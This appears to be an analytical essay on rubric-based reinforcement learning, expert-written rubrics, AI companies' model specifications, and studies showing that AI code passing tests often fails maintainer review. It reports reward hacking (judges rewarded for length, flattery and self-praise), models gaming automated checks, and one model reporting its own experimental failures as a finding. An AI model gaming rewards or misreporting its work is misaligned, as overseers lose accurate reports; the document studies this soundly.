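A developer could add 4 points for mentioning the ambulance in the first sentence. The answer that mentions it late would then score 10 out of 14 and the better one 12, so the rubric would rank these two answers correctly.

But a third answer could begin "Call an ambulance now", then explain at length that most chest pain is harmless, and still score 14 if it covered the remaining items. A criterion against reassurance would fix this, but it would fail in cases where the patient needed reassurance. The first-sentence rule would also need exceptions if the developer reused it elsewhere. For example, an answer to someone who finds a person lying against a live cable should first tell them to switch off the power.

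This looks like the start of the regress of rules for applying rules, and no list of criteria will remove the need for judgement in applying it. But a rubric only has to rank the answers that the model is likely to write, not every imaginable answer, and its writers can stop revising it when the remaining mistakes are rare. They can also include a criterion as general as "a frightened reader could not miss the urgent advice", as long as the judge understands it as a doctor would.

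Each of these ways of stopping has a weakness. Training changes which answers are likely, and pushes the model towards whatever the authors forgot. A general criterion depends on the judge, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge gets criteria wrong. Three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met during training on medical tasks. The share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a better one. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

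*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that judges may favour long answers, flattery and answers that include claims of their own high quality, and that training then rewards these too.

A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when Mahmoud and colleagues gave them the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and 0.85 for factual accuracy.

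Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in how the criteria were weighted. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 per cent for being correct or for leaving something out. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should mention, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead. Dreyfus made a similar objection to programs that needed a rule for every exception. An expert will usually recognise a misleading answer on seeing it, even if they could not have predicted it.

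*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Its researchers tried grouping criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. They then gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. In the chest-pain example, the first two criteria would form a group worth 8 points, and burying the advice to call an ambulance would cancel those points. The answer that did so would score 2 and the better one 8.

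With both changes, the score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though that model had tended to give cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics required. How the points are combined clearly matters, but the cancelling conditions are themselves new written medical judgements. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, which helps to the extent that someone, or some model, can find them in advance.

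### Who writes the rubrics

Writing these standards has become paid work for specialists. 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI produce HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. For PRBench, a 2025 test of professional reasoning, 182 lawyers, financial analysts and other professionals contributed 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria. Scale AI, the company behind PRBench, sells training data to AI developers. Its researchers also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards* and Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

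Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That averages about $50 a day each, or 35 minutes' work, so most of them must have worked only occasionally. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers had not needed such a background.

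Writing rubrics partly resembles the interviews for expert systems. PUFF's builders also worked through particular cases with a specialist, but they needed only one specialist, and the rules they wrote applied to every patient. Most criteria in a rubric apply to a single question. "Tells them to call an ambulance now" is right for the man with chest pain and wrong for someone with a cold. The specialist doesn't have to explain the difference, because the model has to learn it from thousands of rubrics during training. In this respect a criterion is more like a label on a photograph than a rule in MYCIN.

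Specialists may still leave out what they take for granted. A doctor who writes "recommends an ambulance" might not think to add that the advice should be easy to find. Rubrics written by doctors do seem to address mistakes more often than automatically generated ones. In HealthBench, criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried about 22 per cent of the weight, compared with under 9 per cent in the generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because the two collections covered different questions.

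PUFF's builders took the program's diagnoses back to the specialist, a safeguard that rubric writers often lack. The equivalent would be to train a model on a rubric and show the highest-scoring answers to the people who wrote it. A doctor would immediately notice if the advice to call an ambulance was buried in an answer.

### Rules and judgement in the developers' own documents

AI companies also write general standards for how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described the change as a move towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

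*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the case for both rules and judgement. Clear rules are predictable, and it is easy to see when a model has broken one. They do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. But rules cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose.

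Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, partly because it thinks Claude is capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional, and partly because training on a narrow rule might affect Claude's behaviour more widely. Suppose training taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this would not help them. Askell and colleagues worry that the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act accordingly in other conversations. MYCIN did not carry this risk, because a bad rule about tetracycline affected only its conclusions about tetracycline.

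MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to understand its rules well enough that it could have written them itself. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. Training might have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing, and a model with such values could be just as confident. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

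OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the company had dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

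The new Spec also limits that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations people didn't foresee, and one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may say they might regret it, but should not treat its guess about their later feelings as their decision. OpenAI keeps firm safety boundaries and an order of authority that determines whose instructions take priority.

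Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's Model Spec is still mainly a set of rules for action, while Anthropic's document puts more emphasis on character. But both companies now place detailed guidance within broader aims that the model has to interpret.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts more weight on firm limits. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide the company's models from 2027. According to the trade publication THE Journal, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get round a rule to finish it. Microsoft says this is meant to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI. A strict rule suits that aim because a supervisor can check whether a model stopped when told to without judging whether it had a good reason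 to continue.

Firm rules need interpretation too, since a model has to recognise what counts as getting round one. Companies often explain this with examples, much as Polanyi's geology teacher explained what gneiss is by holding up a piece. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about the difficult cases for which a model would need them.

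## Tests of what the training targets leave out, 2025 and 2026

If automatic checks leave out part of what skilled people value, a model trained to pass those checks should do better on them than in those people's judgement. If developers cannot easily supply the missing part, the gap should persist as models improve. Programming is the easiest place to look for this gap, because a computer can test whether code works and shared software projects have maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge".

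### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early comparison of automated test results with human review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Those programmers had written tests for their own solutions, and METR ran these on the model's code without showing them to the model. The code passed 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

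Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one got the main function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair each one, a third of the time the whole task had taken.

Four changes are a very small sample. Even if half of all passing changes deserved merging, four in a row would be rejected one time in 16. The graders were also METR's researchers, who did not maintain the projects.

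A larger study, METR (2026), corrected both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest from September 2025. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code by running tests. METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and it did not tell the maintainers which changes came from a model.

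The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted was credited with 50 per cent. The models' test scores were still 24 percentage points higher than these corrected rates, with a standard error of 2.7. About half the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

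Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. More complete tests might have caught this second group, so part of the gap comes from weak tests rather than standards that only a maintainer can apply.

The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap would also grow as test scores rose, even if the quality of the passing changes stayed the same. If maintainers always accepted half the changes that passed, a rise in a model's test score from 40 to 80 per cent would raise its acceptance rate from 20 to 40 per cent, and the gap would double from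 20 points to 40.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time:

| Model, from oldest to newest | If the tests decide | If the maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
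| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. They show a large difference for every model after the first, but the difference does not grow or shrink steadily.

### Forty hours to write down one task

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. That is at least 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person.

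Much of the time went into finding holes in the criteria. Each author had to try to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then write a good but unusual solution and check that it passed. The finished criteria combine tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and written standards that a language model applies. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it.

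One task was to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaves the same either way, so running it would not reveal a fault. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line of a long warning will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer knew this and made it a reason for rejection.

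Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more such criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning what a good programmer does without being told. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

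Scores from the two latest versions seem at first to show a model that had learned to pass one particular test:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, was about 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the older version and 19 behind on the newer one. Cognition made it by training Kimi K3 further with rewards, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by about 6 points on both versions, so the benefit of that training carried over to the new tasks, and Kimi K3 already had the weakness.

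FrontierCode does not measure the gap directly, because Cognition does not report how the same solutions would score on tests alone. It also covers only what maintainers managed to write down. Their written standards may be stricter than everyday practice, because in 80 per cent of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which makes outside checks difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the verdict "Not enough info" in its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

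### Models at work in a research office

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee would get, and made one attempt with no human help.

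*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

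*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

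The 17-point difference suggests that the index misses something, though not necessarily judgement. An overall index can hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the earlier Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall because of its mathematics, but behind it in software. Epoch's staff do more programming than theorem proving. There are also only 11 tasks. If one model got full marks on two of them, the other got zero on both, and they tied on the rest, the gap would be 18 points.

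That no model met the standard sounds worse than it may be, because a single serious fault is enough for Epoch to send work back. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others. It meets all ten with probability

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

If the model improves to 0.95 on each criterion, the figure becomes 0.60. Steady progress on individual criteria can therefore look like no progress on whole tasks for a long time, followed by a sudden jump. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and a set that drops tasks once models master them will always consist of tasks they fail.

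### Improving a score and choosing a project

Two studies from August 2026 show a sharper contrast within AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

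In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Wang repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance, which is 50 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

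With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is

√(0.5 × 0.5/92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. The best model's 60 per cent was therefore only two standard errors above guessing, and a newer model that scored 50 might be no worse. The shortfall from 77 is over three standard errors, which is harder to put down to luck in the choice of pairs. None of the three newer models narrowed it, although models had improved greatly on other tests.

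The studies differ in whether success can be measured, and also in whether the system can try out its ideas. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy gets a score after each attempt, so it can easily discard bad ideas and keep the best. A model that compares two proposals has to predict which will turn out to be worth doing, without trying either. Search helps with the first task, as it does in go. However, a lower score for sycophancy is only as reliable as the test used to measure it, since systems can over-optimise a measure, as they do with reward models.

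### Signs that the gap is closing

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, is the most important evidence against a lasting gap. On tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that training with automatic checks improves more than the ability to pass them.

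AI agents have also improved at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and people compare each result with what a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. Some of the rise came from better software around the newer models. Even so, the success rate rose about sixfold on a test of whether work would satisfy a client, a standard that is hard to reduce to explicit rules.

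Fable's average at Epoch rose from 65 per cent in October to 82 per cent in November with the next version of the model. Two rounds with so few tasks do not establish a trend, but such a rise would be unlikely if models had stopped improving at work that people grade by hand.

A gap can also persist while both scores rise. According to METR's earlier table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 50 minutes by the tests and 8 by the maintainers. If both figures double every 3.6 months, the maintainers' figure will reach 50 minutes after

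3.6 × log₂(50/8) ≈ 9.5 months

If the two figures grow at the same rate, the delay for GPT-5, with figures of 39 minutes and 2 minutes, would be about 15 months. Maintainers' judgments would always give a lower figure than the tests, but any particular task would come within reach about a year later than the tests suggested, so "the gap persists" would describe a delay and not a limit. METR's data neither confirm nor rule out that the two figures grow at the same rate.

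Models have meanwhile outperformed human experts where the goal is easy to measure. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that deletes the central piece of code from published computer science projects and has an agent try to write a better one. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' own code in 28 of the 48 tests. The gap between skills that are easy to measure and those that are not can therefore remain even if models reach a professional standard on everything, because the measurable skills are still improving too.

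### Could something else explain the gap?

Models may fail because nobody gave them the necessary information. METR checked for this in 2025 by reading every task description, and found them clear. The two projects also held all their discussions in public. Epoch gave its models what a new employee would get. But new employees make mistakes too, and learn from colleagues how things are done. None of these studies gave the same tasks to skilled outsiders with the same information, so some of the gap may come from mistakes any newcomer would make. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid those mistakes would be what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state but have had no occasion to.

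The models may also have made too little effort. METR used a basic set-up in both studies and allowed one attempt without feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR does not claim that models are incapable of passing review, and suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. This is plausible, since a comment such as "you forgot the documentation" could resolve some of them, but a person would again have put part of the standard into words. More effort without a reviewer helps only if the model can detect the faults in its first attempt, and Hong found that models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

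Biased graders could also produce a gap. The maintainers in METR's study did not know who had written each change, but AI code has recognisable patterns, and they might have remembered some of the human changes. But METR favoured the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Automatic graders are sometimes too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject an equally good alternative. When METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

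Disagreement among experts explains part of the gap. Before METR corrected for the human changes that maintainers turned down, the difference was 35 points, so the correction removed 11 of them. In TASTE, disagreement makes the models look closer to the experts than they are. Suppose two experts are each right with probability q and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

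q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q ≈ 0.87. A model that agrees with such an expert 60 per cent of the time must be right about 64 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy between the expert and the model is then 23 points, compared with 17 in the raw scores.

### A study that could decide the matter

METR's gap is large enough to be good evidence that, for models up to late 2025, test pass rates greatly overstated how much of their code was fit to use. The trend is too uncertain to show whether models are catching up on what the tests leave out. Later results show models improving fast at work that people judge, with choosing research projects the main exception. These results do not show how developers achieved the improvement. Models may have generalised from tests and text to good professional work, or companies may have bought thousands of rubrics from professionals and trained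 models on those.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for meeting maintainers' written criteria. Maintainers of projects that neither copy had trained on would then review work from both copies and from skilled outsiders given the same information and time. If the first copy's acceptance rate caught up with its test score as training continued, the written criteria would be unnecessary. If only the second copy's acceptance rate rose, the criteria would explain the improvement.

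At least two maintainers should review each change, to measure how often they disagree. The study would also need to be large, because halving METR's standard error for the trend, which was 5.5 points a year, would take about four times as many reviews, or nearly 1,200. Counting reviews would be better than timing programmers who use AI, because many now run agents on several tasks at once, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report.

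Research proposals need a different test. TASTE compares models' judgments with experts' opinions, but Meehl and Dawes found that experts' predictions are often less accurate than a simple formula's, so a model that disagrees with the experts could be right. Checking this would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and waiting to see which was worth doing. The 92 pairs would require 184 research projects, and people would still have to judge the results.
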